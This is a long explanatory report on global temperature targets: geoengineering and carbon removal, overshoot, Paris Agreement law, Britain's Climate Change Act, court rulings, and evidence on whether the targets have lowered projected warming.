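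A welfare measure would capture the human outcomes that temperature leaves out, but it would neglect future harm. Income, schooling and life expectancy don't fall as soon as emissions rise. A country can improve all three for decades by burning coal, while much of the damage reaches people in other countries or people who aren't born yet. Judged by the Human Development Index alone, a world on course for 4°C could look like a success until quite late. Temperature is also slow to change, but it does respond to emissions.

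Sector targets come closest to the instructions that Victor and Kennel wanted. Gates wants every COP to review five sectors, which he says produce these shares of emissions: manufacturing (30%), electricity (28%), agriculture (19%), transport (16%) and buildings (7%). For each sector, governments would track the "Green Premium", the extra cost of the clean option, which an energy minister can influence directly, unlike the global temperature. The premium is already zero or negative for solar and wind power, but over 100% for jet fuel.

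With sector targets alone, governments would lose track of total emissions. Even if electricity, transport and buildings stopped emitting, about half of emissions would remain. A zero premium also doesn't guarantee that anyone will close a working coal plant, and Hausfather points out that new drilling methods have made oil and gas cheaper too. Governments would still need a carbon budget to decide how fast each sector must change, and they can't calculate one without a temperature limit.

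## Can the number be met while its purpose is missed?

A limit on global average temperature doesn't restrict how people meet it, so they could meet it without preventing much of the harm it is meant to prevent. They could reflect sunlight away from Earth while carbon dioxide keeps building up. Or they could let the temperature pass the limit and bring it down decades later by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Serious researchers study both approaches, usually for good reasons, and neither is inherently a way to evade the limit's purpose.

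### Cooling with particles

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, without lowering carbon dioxide. In the best-studied version, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form reflective droplets. Rain washes such droplets out of the lower air within days, but at that height they last about a year. Reflecting less than 1% of incoming sunlight would cool the planet by about 1°C.

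The Royal Society's briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025) estimates that 1°C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 18 million tonnes. Temperatures would start to fall within a couple of years, faster than with any other known method.

The particles don't reduce the carbon dioxide in the air. Suppose the world reached 1.5°C, kept emitting 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for another 50 years, and used particles to hold the temperature there. It would emit 2,100 billion tonnes more, and by the end the particles would be offsetting about 0.95°C of warming. If land and ocean went on absorbing their usual share, carbon dioxide in the air would reach roughly double its pre-industrial level. The world would still meet its temperature target, but a doubling lowers the pH of surface seawater by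 about 0.25, more than the limit of 0.2 that the German Advisory Council proposed.

### The same average with different rain

If particles that dim sunlight held warming to 1.5°C, the world would also be drier on average than if emissions cuts did. Carbon dioxide heats the air directly, which slightly suppresses rain, but it also warms the surface, which increases evaporation and therefore rain. Dimming sunlight cancels the extra evaporation, while the carbon dioxide still in the air continues to suppress rain.

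The effects also depend on where the particles are released. If a country released them in only one hemisphere, that hemisphere would cool and the tropical rain belt would shift towards the other. Volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere have caused droughts in the Sahel this way. In early simulations, releasing the particles over the equator greatly reduced rainfall there. Researchers now usually simulate releasing similar amounts in both hemispheres, which cools the planet in a pattern that broadly matches greenhouse warming.

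Even with warming held at 1.5°C, two leading climate models give different regional rainfall. In some regions, models differ on whether rainfall would rise or fall (Lazard 2026, in the Carnegie Endowment collection *Planetary Power*). Spraying sea salt to brighten ocean clouds, the other leading cooling method, is riskier in some places. In simulations that brighten clouds over the south-east Atlantic, the Amazon warms, dries and begins to die back.

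A careful programme to cool the planet with particles could produce the same global temperature as a reckless one. The Royal Society expects a careful programme to reduce sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall on average, compared with the same greenhouse gases and no particles.

### If the cooling stops

The droplets have to be replaced constantly because they fall out of the air much sooner than carbon dioxide leaves it. If people stopped replacing them for good, at least half of the hidden warming would return within ten years. In the 50-year example, that is nearly 0.5°C in a decade, not counting any warming from new emissions, compared with 0.27°C per decade now. Many ecosystems could not adapt that fast.

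An accident or political dispute that interrupted the programme for a few months to a year would probably do little damage. The danger is a stop that no country is willing and able to reverse, and the programme might have to run for many decades or even centuries.

Most supporters propose a more modest plan than the 50-year example, called "peak-shaving", in which particles limit the temperature for a while as emissions fall and carbon dioxide removal grows. But the particles can be phased out only if that removal happens. *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (Schleussner and colleagues, 2024) warns that uncertainty about the climate and future emissions could turn peak-shaving into a commitment to several centuries of both particles and removal.

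### Research or non-use?

One reason to research solar geoengineering is that governments may one day have to choose between it and severe warming. The Royal Society thinks deploying it alongside other policies could be less risky than warming without it, but only as a supplement to emissions cuts. Research has already shown why releasing particles in only one hemisphere is dangerous, which is useful to know before a country facing lethal heatwaves tries it.

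Opponents of solar geoengineering, including more than 600 academics, want governments to agree not to develop it. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* lists five commitments: no public funding for development, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment, and no support for geoengineering as a policy option in international bodies. The campaign argues that the worst risks are political. Better models can't determine who would control the world's temperature or what people harmed by the technology could do.

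In the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), law professor Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh says, "We would be answering one experiment on the climate system with a second." Her co-author Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist, adds that no small test could show what full deployment would do.

Cramer's point is strong, and the Royal Society's figures support it. A three-month trial in the tropics would have to be three times the size of the Pinatubo eruption for satellites to confidently detect its effect on the Earth's energy balance. Local results would be even harder to interpret. In four simulations that differed only in natural variability, the first ten years of cooling looked different in Beijing each time: a rebound in warming in one, continued warming in another, a levelling off in the third and a recovery in the fourth.

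The campaign is less convincing when it rejects any comparison of the risks of particles with the risks of warming. The dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions, as the campaign replies, but Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors write about a world that is about to pass 1.5°C anyway, and a cautious person would want to compare both dangers. The practical disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because the campaign would stop field trials and the building of equipment but leave ordinary atmospheric and climate research alone.

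Governments have settled very little about solar geoengineering. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions and adopted neither. African environment ministers have called for a non-use mechanism, and Mexico has announced a ban on experiments. In May 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change, but considered further research under global oversight prudent. Around the same time, extreme heat prompted India's main government think tank to set up a working group on solar geoengineering, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*. In November, Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders.

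### How removal got into the scenarios

Solar geoengineering is still a proposal, but the economic models behind the temperature targets have relied on late carbon dioxide removal for years. Researchers often set a limit for 2100 and none for the decades before it. Because the models discount future costs, removal in the distant future is very cheap in them. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a $200 cost for removing a tonne in 2080 counts as about $14 today. The models will then use that removal in place of any present-day emissions cut that costs more than $14 a tonne.

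Under a carbon budget, later removals cancel out earlier emissions. If one world emitted 600 billion tonnes more CO2 than another by 2050 and removed that extra amount by 2100, both would end the century with the same total and nearly the same temperature. But the first world would have been about 0.27°C warmer at mid-century.

Removal also kept the targets achievable in scenarios as emissions rose. The IPCC reported in 2014 that the scenarios most likely to stay below 2°C typically relied on new forests and on power stations that burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide, mostly after 2050. Pathways to 1.5°C relied on removal even more, because nearly all of them exceeded the limit before returning to it, as *Constraints on global temperature target overshoot* (2017) found for a mid-range climate response.

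### From 2 billion tonnes to 15 billion

People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it by planting and restoring forests and managing soils. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, compare this with three scenarios. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) gives the amounts, in billions of tonnes a year:

| Scenario | Removal in 2050 | Removal in 2100 | Warming |
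|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible ambition | 8.8 | 15.3 | Peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, then falls to 1.5°C |
| Deep cuts begin after 2035 | 7.0 | 23.6 | Peaks at 1.7–2.0°C, then falls to 1.5°C |
| Current pledges, without the US | 5.9 | 12.0 | 1.7–2.7°C in 2100 and still rising |

Waiting ten years adds at least 150 billion tonnes to the carbon dioxide that people have to remove. Governments plan to remove only 3.6 billion tonnes a year in 2050, well under half of what the most ambitious scenario requires.

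The newer methods, such as machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, remove 2 million tonnes a year. That amount is growing by 40% a year. At that rate it would reach about 11 million tonnes in 2030, but the most ambitious scenarios include 70 million by then. The growth needed up to 2050 is conceivable, since it lies between the rates that solar panels and electric cars achieved. But those products had many customers, while Microsoft alone accounts for 82% of purchases of newer removals. In recent years companies have also built only a fifth of the removal capacity they planned.

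Land is the main constraint on the older methods. The IPCC's 2018 special report included pathways in which energy crops cover up to 6 million square kilometres by 2050, almost twice the area of India. *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* warns that energy crops and new forests would compete with food and wildlife for land. Trees planted on grassland can also dry up streams, and they absorb more sunlight than the grass they replace, which offsets some of the cooling.

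Capture machines need less land but a lot of energy. They use roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours of heat and electricity per tonne, so removing a billion tonnes a year would take about 2,000 terawatt-hours, equal to around a fifteenth of the world's electricity. According to the more reliable estimates, most methods could each remove only about a billion tonnes a year. Several need the same plant material, so their potentials can't simply be added together. *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Roe and colleagues, 2024) found that the scenarios closest to sustainable development used less removal overall.

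Bringing the temperature down takes far more removal than holding it steady. At 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, going from 1.8 back to 1.5°C means removing about 670 billion tonnes on top of whatever people are still emitting. At $200 a tonne, that would cost more than the world's annual output. According to SRM360's *UNEP Avoids SRM in Report on “Inevitable” Overshoot of 1.5°C*, UNEP concluded in September 2026 that even an optimistic expansion of removal is unlikely to lower the temperature by more than a few tenths of a degree this century. A return from 1.8°C is therefore near the limit of what is plausible, and a return from 2.5°C this century is well beyond it.

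Schleussner and colleagues add that the climate may respond more strongly than expected. They recommend preparing to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide as insurance. Scenarios that use all the available removal capacity just to reach net zero leave none in reserve.

### What does not come back

*Possibility for strong northern hemisphere high-latitude cooling under negative emissions* notes that in climate models, much of climate change is largely reversible after carbon dioxide is removed, as long as the world hasn't crossed certain thresholds. If everything reversed, late removal would still expose people to decades of extra heat, but the world would end up much the same as it would have without that heat.

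Schleussner and colleagues compared pathways that exceed 1.5°C and then return to it with pathways that never exceed it. Each century above 1.5°C adds about 40 centimetres to sea level by 2300, on top of a rise of about 80 centimetres without overshoot. In a bad case the rise could be about three times the central estimate. Thawing permafrost and warming peat also release more carbon, but this adds only about 0.02°C of warming by 2300 for each century of overshoot.

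In two detailed climate models, regional climates at the same global temperature differed for centuries between runs with and without an earlier overshoot, especially around the North Atlantic, where ocean currents recovered late. In one model, north-western Europe cooled for a time and then warmed again. The size of these effects differed between the models, so the regional forecasts are not reliable, but results from both suggest that the global average is a worse guide to local climate after temperatures peak than before.

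Bringing the temperature down is still worthwhile. A decline of 0.03 to 0.04°C per decade would avoid about 40 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300, compared with staying at the peak. But at that pace, getting from 1.8 to 1.5°C takes around 85 years, so a town deciding how high to build its sea wall has to plan for the peak.

Lost lives and extinct species don't return, and lost income may not either. The economy recovers from a hot year that lowers only that year's output, but it stays smaller if the heat also lowers growth, for example because children miss school. Schongart, Schwarz and colleagues (2025), in *Temporary Warming, Lasting Losses*, conclude that the economic damage from overshoot may be irreversible within this century.

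Tipping points are harder to assess. A British study simulated overshoot up to 2100, but the UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways annex 4* states that some changes take centuries to reverse. The simulations could therefore show where tipping points did not occur, but not whether a change still visible in 2100 was permanent.

### Does the Paris Agreement rule out either route?

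Article 2.1(a), the clause with the two numbers, does not mention how to meet them, but other parts of the agreement do. In Article 4.1, governments aim for emissions to peak as soon as possible, for "rapid reductions thereafter", and for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Reflective particles contribute nothing to that balance, so a world that kept emitting under a layer of them could satisfy Article 2.1(a) but would fail Article 4.1. It would also fail the 1992 convention's objective of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations, which has no number but is harder to meet while missing its purpose.

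This stops solar geoengineering from replacing emissions cuts, but it doesn't forbid using both. Wewerinke-Singh and her colleagues argue that wider international law does forbid it. In recent advisory opinions, international courts have confirmed that states must take precautions against serious environmental harm, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights put the burden of proof on those who want to carry out a risky activity. The argument is serious, but no court has yet adopted this interpretation. Advisory opinions aren't binding, and a court would still have to accept that no evidence could show the risk to be tolerable.

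Late removal has firmer support in the text, because Article 4.1 explicitly counts removals and allows the balance between emissions and removals to arrive as late as 2099. The stronger textual objection is the word "holding" in Article 2.1(a). A government can hardly claim to be holding warming well below 2°C while letting it pass 2°C for fifty years. The wording on 1.5°C, "pursuing efforts to limit", is looser. But the University of Amsterdam reports the legal scholars' view that governments have adopted the IPCC's definition, under which limiting warming to 1.5°C allows at most a limited overshoot, of about 0.1°C. According to JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), the lowest peak in the new scenarios is about 1.7°C, so on this reading the world can no longer meet the 1.5°C goal, even if warming returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

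The references to food and development loosely limit both routes. Article 2.1(b) calls for low-emission development "in a manner that does not threaten food production", which would weigh against covering farmland with energy crops. Articles 2 and 4.1 both set their aims in the context of sustainable development and ending poverty. A lawyer could use these phrases to challenge a plan that caused hunger, but they don't cap plantations or set a minimum for rainfall.

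### Gaming, or an incomplete measure?

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a stated objective while defeating its purpose. The scenarios fit this definition, though nobody needed to cheat. Researchers asked for the cheapest way to reach a temperature in 2100, and the resulting scenarios exceeded it for decades because the instructions did not penalize doing so. The modelling teams published how much carbon removal they assumed, so critics could object. The fault lay in the question, which researchers can improve by limiting the peak temperature as well as the final one.

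Most research on solar geoengineering is sincere in the same way. The Royal Society states that reflective particles wouldn't stop the ocean from becoming more acidic, which it wouldn't say if it hoped to pass off a lower temperature as a solved problem.

Governments are harder to judge. One that approves new oil fields today and relies on carbon removals in the 2070s may believe in those removals, or may find it convenient that its successors will have to pay for them. Its budget is better evidence of its intentions than its speeches. So far only the EU has written a binding amount of removal into law, 310 million tonnes a year from land by 2030. A government that meant to keep its promise could also set separate targets for removal and for emissions cuts, so that it could not use removals it hopes for in 2070 to justify emissions now.

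## What have the targets changed in policy, law and public debate?

When the British government announced its net-zero target in June 2019, such targets covered about 1% of the world's emissions. By October 2025 they covered around three quarters, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025), even though the Trump administration had abandoned the American one. Of all the changes in policy since Paris, this one has the plainest link to the temperature goal. Any limit on warming requires net zero carbon dioxide emissions eventually, and the date many governments chose, 2050, comes from the IPCC's pathways for 1.5°C. (China chose 2060 and India 2070.)

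Governments' plans for the next decade are much weaker than their distant targets, which are easy to announce. In October 2026 UNEP calculated that the latest national plans, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035, while its scenario for staying below 2°C requires a 24% cut, according to the UNEP summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Meeting a target is poor evidence that the target had any effect, because countries on track for their pledges have typically set targets weaker than existing trends would deliver (Rogelj, 2026).

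### Britain's Climate Change Act

A national law can make a temperature goal enforceable in court, and the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 was the first to set legally binding emissions targets. Two Friends of the Earth campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, wrote the first draft in 2005. The Labour government resisted it at first. In September 2006 David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took up the cause to improve his party's image, and Labour ministers gave way within weeks because they didn't want theirs to be the only major party against the bill. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for it and five Conservatives voted against.

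The bill's original target was a 60% cut in emissions by 2050 from 1990 levels. That figure dated from a royal commission of 2000, which had started from 550 parts per million, the concentration European ministers had paired with 2°C. By 2008 that pairing was out of date, so a new advisory body, the Climate Change Committee, worked the figure out again. It wanted the central estimate of warming in 2100 to be close to 2°C and the chance of 4°C to be very small. For that, the world had to roughly halve its emissions by 2050, which left a little over two tonnes a year for each person. Equal shares gave the UK approximately:

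77 million people × 2.1 tonnes ≈ 160 million tonnes a year

Britain emitted about 800 million tonnes in 1990, so the cut had to be 80%. Using equal shares was an ethical choice by the committee. It was fairly lenient on Britain, because the shares applied only in 2050 and left out the emissions from two centuries of burning coal.

Ministers accepted the 80% target. Under the Act they must also set five-year carbon budgets, twelve years in advance, and publish policies capable of meeting them. The committee advises on the budgets, but ministers set them and choose the policies. Like the Paris goal, the Act fixes a result and leaves the means open. But the Act's target is for emissions, which a government can influence directly and count every year, and judges can hold ministers to it. The High Court ruled the government's plan unlawful in July 2022, because it didn't show in enough detail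 how the target would be met, and ruled against the revised plan in May 2024.

The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C led ministers to ask the committee whether the 80% target was still enough. In May 2019 it recommended net zero by 2050, reasoning that similar action elsewhere would give the world a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Theresa May's government then introduced an order to replace "80%" with "100%" in section 1 of the Act, which the Commons approved without a vote. The committee expected net zero to require investment of 1 to 2% of GDP. Its latest estimate of the net cost is 0.2% of GDP, or about £70 per person a year.

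Campaigners and party rivalry produced the Act, but the temperature goal helps explain how strict it was. Both the 80% and the 100% emissions cuts came from reasoning that started with a limit on warming.

Party rivalry now threatens Britain's Climate Change Act. In June 2026 MPs approved a carbon budget that requires an 87% cut in emissions by 2040, over Conservative and Reform UK opposition (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*). The Conservatives have promised to repeal the Act, and UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a repeal motion by one of their MPs for September 2026. Worldwide, 69 countries have framework climate laws, up from four in 2008, and the Climate Change Committee names Denmark, France, Mexico, Sweden and New Zealand among those that drew on the British one.

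### Companies and central banks

Companies also translate the temperature targets into percentage cuts in emissions. The Science Based Targets initiative, which environmental groups and the UN Global Compact launched in 2015, checks corporate targets against temperature pathways. Under its simplest method, a company aiming for 1.5°C cuts its emissions each year by at least 4.2% of the starting level. For "well below 2°C", the figure was 2.5%. After ten years, a company that started at a million tonnes a year would have to be down to 580,000 at the first rate or 750,000 at the second. Every company with the same temperature goal has to cut by the same percentage, so the largest emitters are still allowed to emit the most.

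Thousands of companies have committed to emissions targets, but those that miss them face few consequences. In a 2025 study in Nature Climate Change, Xiaoyan Jiang and colleagues examined 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Nine per cent had missed their targets, and another 31% had stopped mentioning them. Almost none of the failures attracted press coverage.

Central banks use temperature limits to sort climate scenarios. The Network for Greening the Financial System, which eight central banks and supervisors founded in 2017, publishes a scenario in which warming returns to about 1.5°C, others near 2°C, and one for current policies at around 3°C. Banks and insurers then estimate their losses in each. When the Bank of England ran such an exercise in 2021, climate risks reduced participants' projected profits by 10 to 15% a year on average. Weaknesses in the underlying research carry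 over into these estimates. The network's 2024 scenarios, for example, used damage estimates from the Potsdam study that Nature later retracted.

### What courts have taken the goal to require

The first big court ruling came from the Netherlands, where Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the state for planning too small an emissions cut by 2020. The government expected a cut of about 20% from 1990 levels, having earlier aimed for 30%. In June 2015, six months before the Paris Agreement, a court in The Hague ordered a cut of at least 25%, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019.

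The 25% figure came from the IPCC's 2007 table of national emissions cuts. Like the negotiators before them, the judges took 2°C as the agreed limit, found the table's range for industrialised countries, 25 to 40%, and ordered the minimum. They based the order on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life and family life. The state could have argued for a different share, but it never explained why less than 25% would be enough. It closed a coal power station in Amsterdam early to comply, and emissions in 2020 were about 25% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic.

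Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, used the same reasoning to sue the oil company Shell. In May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% by 2030 from 2019 levels. The order covered emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, but for customers and suppliers the company only had to make its best efforts. The court took the 45% from the IPCC's typical global figure for 1.5°C, but applied it to a single company and measured it from 2019 instead of 2010.

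An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to help limit dangerous climate change, but it could not find a percentage reduction that applied specifically to Shell. For example, if Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning coal, Shell's reported emissions would rise while global emissions fell. The judges also doubted that lower sales by Shell would reduce emissions, because other suppliers could sell the fuel instead. The court seems right about the arithmetic, because a global average doesn't determine how much each emitter should cut, as the lower court had largely assumed it did. Milieudefensie took the case to the Supreme Court.

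In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, who are at particular risk in heatwaves. It found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life. The judges used 1.5°C as their reference for risk but didn't prescribe a percentage cut in Swiss emissions. They required each state to aim for net zero within about three decades, set interim targets, and quantify its remaining emissions through a carbon budget or something equivalent.

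Switzerland had no such budget and had missed its own target for 2020. One estimate before the court gave it an equal share per person of the global budget for a two-in-three chance of 1.5°C:

400 billion tonnes × 0.11% of the world's people = 440 million tonnes from 2020

Under Swiss plans that would run out in about 2034. The Swiss parliament replied with a declaration that the country was already doing enough.

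The International Court of Justice went furthest in interpreting the temperature goal. After a campaign led by Vanuatu, the UN General Assembly asked the court what states owe one another on climate change, and the judges answered unanimously in July 2025. They held that 1.5°C is now the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. The treaty's wording alone hardly supports that, but the judges relied on what governments had agreed since, notably at Glasgow and Dubai. Each government's national plan must therefore reflect its highest possible ambition and be capable of making an adequate contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. A state that fails to act with due diligence, including over fossil fuel production and subsidies, may be committing a wrongful act, and may owe reparations if a claimant can show that the failure caused the damage.

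An advisory opinion isn't binding, and the judges gave no formula for an "adequate" contribution. Governments have never agreed on how to divide the effort either. Of these four rulings, only Urgenda set a percentage that survived appeal, and in that case the IPCC had already published a range of emissions cuts for rich countries as a group.

### Has the goal lowered projected warming?

Two organisations, UNEP and Climate Action Tracker, regularly estimate how much warming current policies would cause. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* gives figures for the time of the Paris Agreement and for 2024 and 2025. Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research groups, published its *CAT global update* in November 2025 and its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) a year later. The table shows both organisations' central estimates of warming by 2100.

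| | Around 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker | 3.6°C | 2.7°C | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |
| UNEP | 3–3.5°C | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |

Both series show a fall, but they differ on when it happened. Most of the fall in Climate Action Tracker's estimate had happened by 2021, and the group considers action to have stalled since. UNEP's estimate was still within its original range in 2024. The smaller changes have little to do with policy. Climate Action Tracker's drop in 2025 came largely from a new way of extending China's emissions to 2100, and its rise in 2026 came mostly from updated data. UNEP likewise attributed 0.1°C of its 2025 improvement to changes in method.

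Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute, one of the groups behind the tracker, credits the Paris Agreement with reforms and investment that "would simply not have happened without it". Some of them surely wouldn't have, but the whole fall can't be due to the agreement, let alone to its temperature goal.

Cheap solar power is the main rival explanation. According to *全球排放放缓，但仍将急速冲破2℃升温阈值*, a report in China Science Daily (许, 2026), since 2015 the world has added about three times as much renewable capacity as expected, and seven times as much solar. Wind and solar avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Panel prices had already fallen by more than half before the Paris Agreement, largely because of Chinese factories and German subsidies that began in 2000. Concern about the climate helped motivate those subsidies, so climate policy deserves some credit, but Germany did not need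 a global temperature goal to introduce them.

Part of the fall also comes from correcting a forecast that was too pessimistic. Fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than analysts predicted ten years ago, and some of that slowdown would have happened anyway. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate over the past decade, they would now be about 5 billion tonnes higher. The pandemic accounts for some of the difference, and wars have also played a part. *World goes over climate cliff* (Beament, 2026) attributes the small drop in fossil emissions expected for 2026 partly to the Iran conflict.

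### Studies of laws and targets

The temperature goal applied to nearly every country at once, so researchers have no unaffected group of countries for comparison. They can better estimate the effects of national laws, because some countries passed them early and others late or never.

*Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) covers 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. Each new law reduced carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 0.78% in its first three years and by 1.79% after that. At that rate, a country with ten established laws would emit about 17% less than without them. Worldwide, the laws cut emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016. The effect came mainly from acts of parliament and from countries with a strong rule of law, as one would expect if the laws caused the reductions.

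In Carbon Brief's *Guest post*, the same researchers later credited climate laws with 1.3 billion tonnes of the 1.5-billion-tonne fall in the G7 countries' annual emissions between 1999 and 2019. That share is surprisingly large, given that shale gas was displacing American coal at the time. The number of laws can also reflect a country's general willingness to cut emissions, and counting them gives a carbon tax the same weight as a new advisory council.

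The most relevant evidence on targets comes from *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 3,917 policies in 43 countries from 2000 to 2022. It controlled for fixed differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in a given year. The paper estimated that policies cut emissions in 2022 by 3.1 billion tonnes, about half the earlier estimate for 2016, though the new estimate covers fewer countries.

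They then checked whether policies worked better alongside a long-term target. In countries with an absolute target, meaning a fixed cut from a base year, each additional policy was associated with a fall of about 0.15% in emissions per unit of GDP. The association was about half as large in countries with a relative target, such as a cut compared with expected growth. In countries without a target, additional policies had no detectable effect. Net-zero targets were too recent to assess.

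Countries that adopt firm targets probably differ from the rest in other ways, so the targets may not explain all of this gap. The absolute targets were mostly Kyoto-style cuts from 1990 levels, so the best evidence that targets help concerns national emissions targets, the kind governments set aside at Copenhagen when they settled on a temperature goal.

Studies of Britain use a method called synthetic control. Researchers combine data from other countries to build an artificial Britain that matches the real one before a policy starts, then see whether the two diverge. *Using a Synthetic Control Method to Replicate a Study* revisits work by Lépissier and Mildenberger on a British climate programme from 2001. They found that Britain's emissions per person in 2005 were 9.8% below those of the artificial Britain, so the country was apparently cutting emissions well before it had a legal target.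 Leaving Trinidad and Tobago out of the artificial Britain lowers the estimate to 6.3%.

There is less evidence that the 2008 Act reduced emissions. *Did the UK's 2008 Climate Change Act actually work?*, a student thesis, finds an effect on transport emissions but none on total carbon dioxide. CCCEP's *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act*, a review from a British research centre, calls the Act "instrumental" in advancing climate action. Both could be right, because the Act may have had an indirect effect. The largest change came in electricity, where coal's share fell from 40% in 2012 to 7% in 2017 as a carbon tax on power stations more than tripled. The Act may have made ministers more willing to impose the tax, though it didn't close any coal plants itself. Comparing emission curves can't easily show that kind of influence.

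Investors took the Paris Agreement seriously. *Propensity score with factor loadings* (2025) used four statistical methods to estimate the agreement's effect on the returns of affected European stocks and found losses of roughly 4 to 7%. Share prices reflect what investors expect governments to do, and governments may do less.

### "Twelve years left"

The targets also changed how people talk about the time left to act on climate change. After the IPCC published its special report in October 2018, people soon began treating its figure for 2030 as a deadline. The Guardian's headline said the world had twelve years to limit a climate catastrophe, and within months some politicians and protesters were speaking as if the world would end in 2030.

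In "Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous", a 2019 comment in Nature Climate Change, Shinichiro Asayama, Mike Hulme and colleagues objected to treating 2030 as a deadline. Nothing in the climate changes abruptly at the end of that year, and they worried that people would stop listening once the deadline had passed without visible disaster, or would give up because they thought it was too late. They also worried that a sense of emergency might make drastic measures such as solar geoengineering easier to justify. They wanted the IPCC to challenge the deadline publicly.

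Past warnings give some support to the worry that climate deadlines lose credibility when they pass. In 2007 the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, said that action after 2012 would be too late, and the 2016 UNEP report prompted headlines about three years to save 1.5°C. But a carbon budget does run out, and a call to act "as soon as possible" puts little pressure on finance ministers. The school strikes and Britain's net-zero law came in the same months as the talk of "twelve years". That may be a coincidence, but it is hard to argue that talk of deadlines paralysed everyone.

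Experiments offer only indirect evidence about motivation. In a 2024 study in Science Advances, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven kinds of climate message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased sharing of information on social media the most. But no message got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. If deadlines work like other alarming messages, they probably increase talk more than effort. The study didn't test a deadline, though, and its participants were online volunteers rather than officials who write energy policy.

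### What received less attention

Research has concentrated on warming near the targets. Florian Jehn and colleagues counted mentions of different temperatures in IPCC reports and found in 2021 that warming of 3°C and above received much less attention than its likelihood warranted. A follow-up found that the focus had shifted further towards 2°C and below. This is understandable, because governments had asked for work on 1.5°C, and that work produced the strongest evidence that half a degree matters. But current policies lead to about 2.7°C and the targets are unlikely to be met, so planners arguably need to know more about a 3°C world than about one that meets them.

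Adaptation is the more serious case of neglect. UNEP estimated in 2025 that developing countries will need $310 to 365 billion a year for it by 2035, but in 2023 they received $26 billion in international public finance. The temperature goal is only partly responsible. Many environmentalists distrusted adaptation long before Paris, and Al Gore called it "a kind of laziness" in 1992. Rich countries also gain less from a sea wall in Bangladesh than from lower emissions there. Still, governments that promise to respect a limit have an excuse not to prepare for missing it. They did not agree on indicators for the Paris Agreement's adaptation goal until the Belém conference in 2025, where they adopted 59.

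Britain's Climate Change Act covers both emissions and adaptation. It requires governments to assess climate risks every five years and publish a programme to address them, a duty that few other countries have put into law. Yet when the Climate Change Committee reviewed progress in 2025, it did not rate delivery as good for any adaptation outcome. The Act sets a percentage target for cutting emissions but no comparable target for flood defences or overheating in hospitals.

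## What happens when a limit is about to be passed?

In October 2026 UNEP told governments that long-term warming above 1.5°C was "imminent and unavoidable". A year earlier it had expected this "very likely within the next decade". Scientists will not be able to say with confidence which year warming passed 1.5°C until well afterwards, and governments haven't agreed on what the target will require of them once warming exceeds it.

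### Which year will it be?

Forster and colleagues' central estimate is that warming will pass 1.5°C around 2030 if it continues at its recent rate, and Climate Action Tracker expects the same. But the likely range for warming so far is wide. If the true figure is at the low end, warming would pass 1.5°C around 2040, and if it is at the high end, warming already did so in about 2018.

A difference of 0.1°C in estimates of current warming moves the estimated date of passing a limit by almost four years, and the main organisations differ by about that much. Climate Action Tracker puts warming in 2024 at 1.3°C, while UNEP's figure in September 2026 was around 1.4°C, according to Argus Media. Roughly half of that difference is due to the two additional years of warming.

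Estimates for single years differ too. For 2024, the Copernicus climate service reported 1.60°C and the WMO 1.55°C, while Forster and colleagues give 1.51°C. The WMO's figure for 2025 was lower, at 1.44°C. The groups behind these records fill gaps in Arctic and nineteenth-century ocean data differently, and the missing measurements can no longer be taken.

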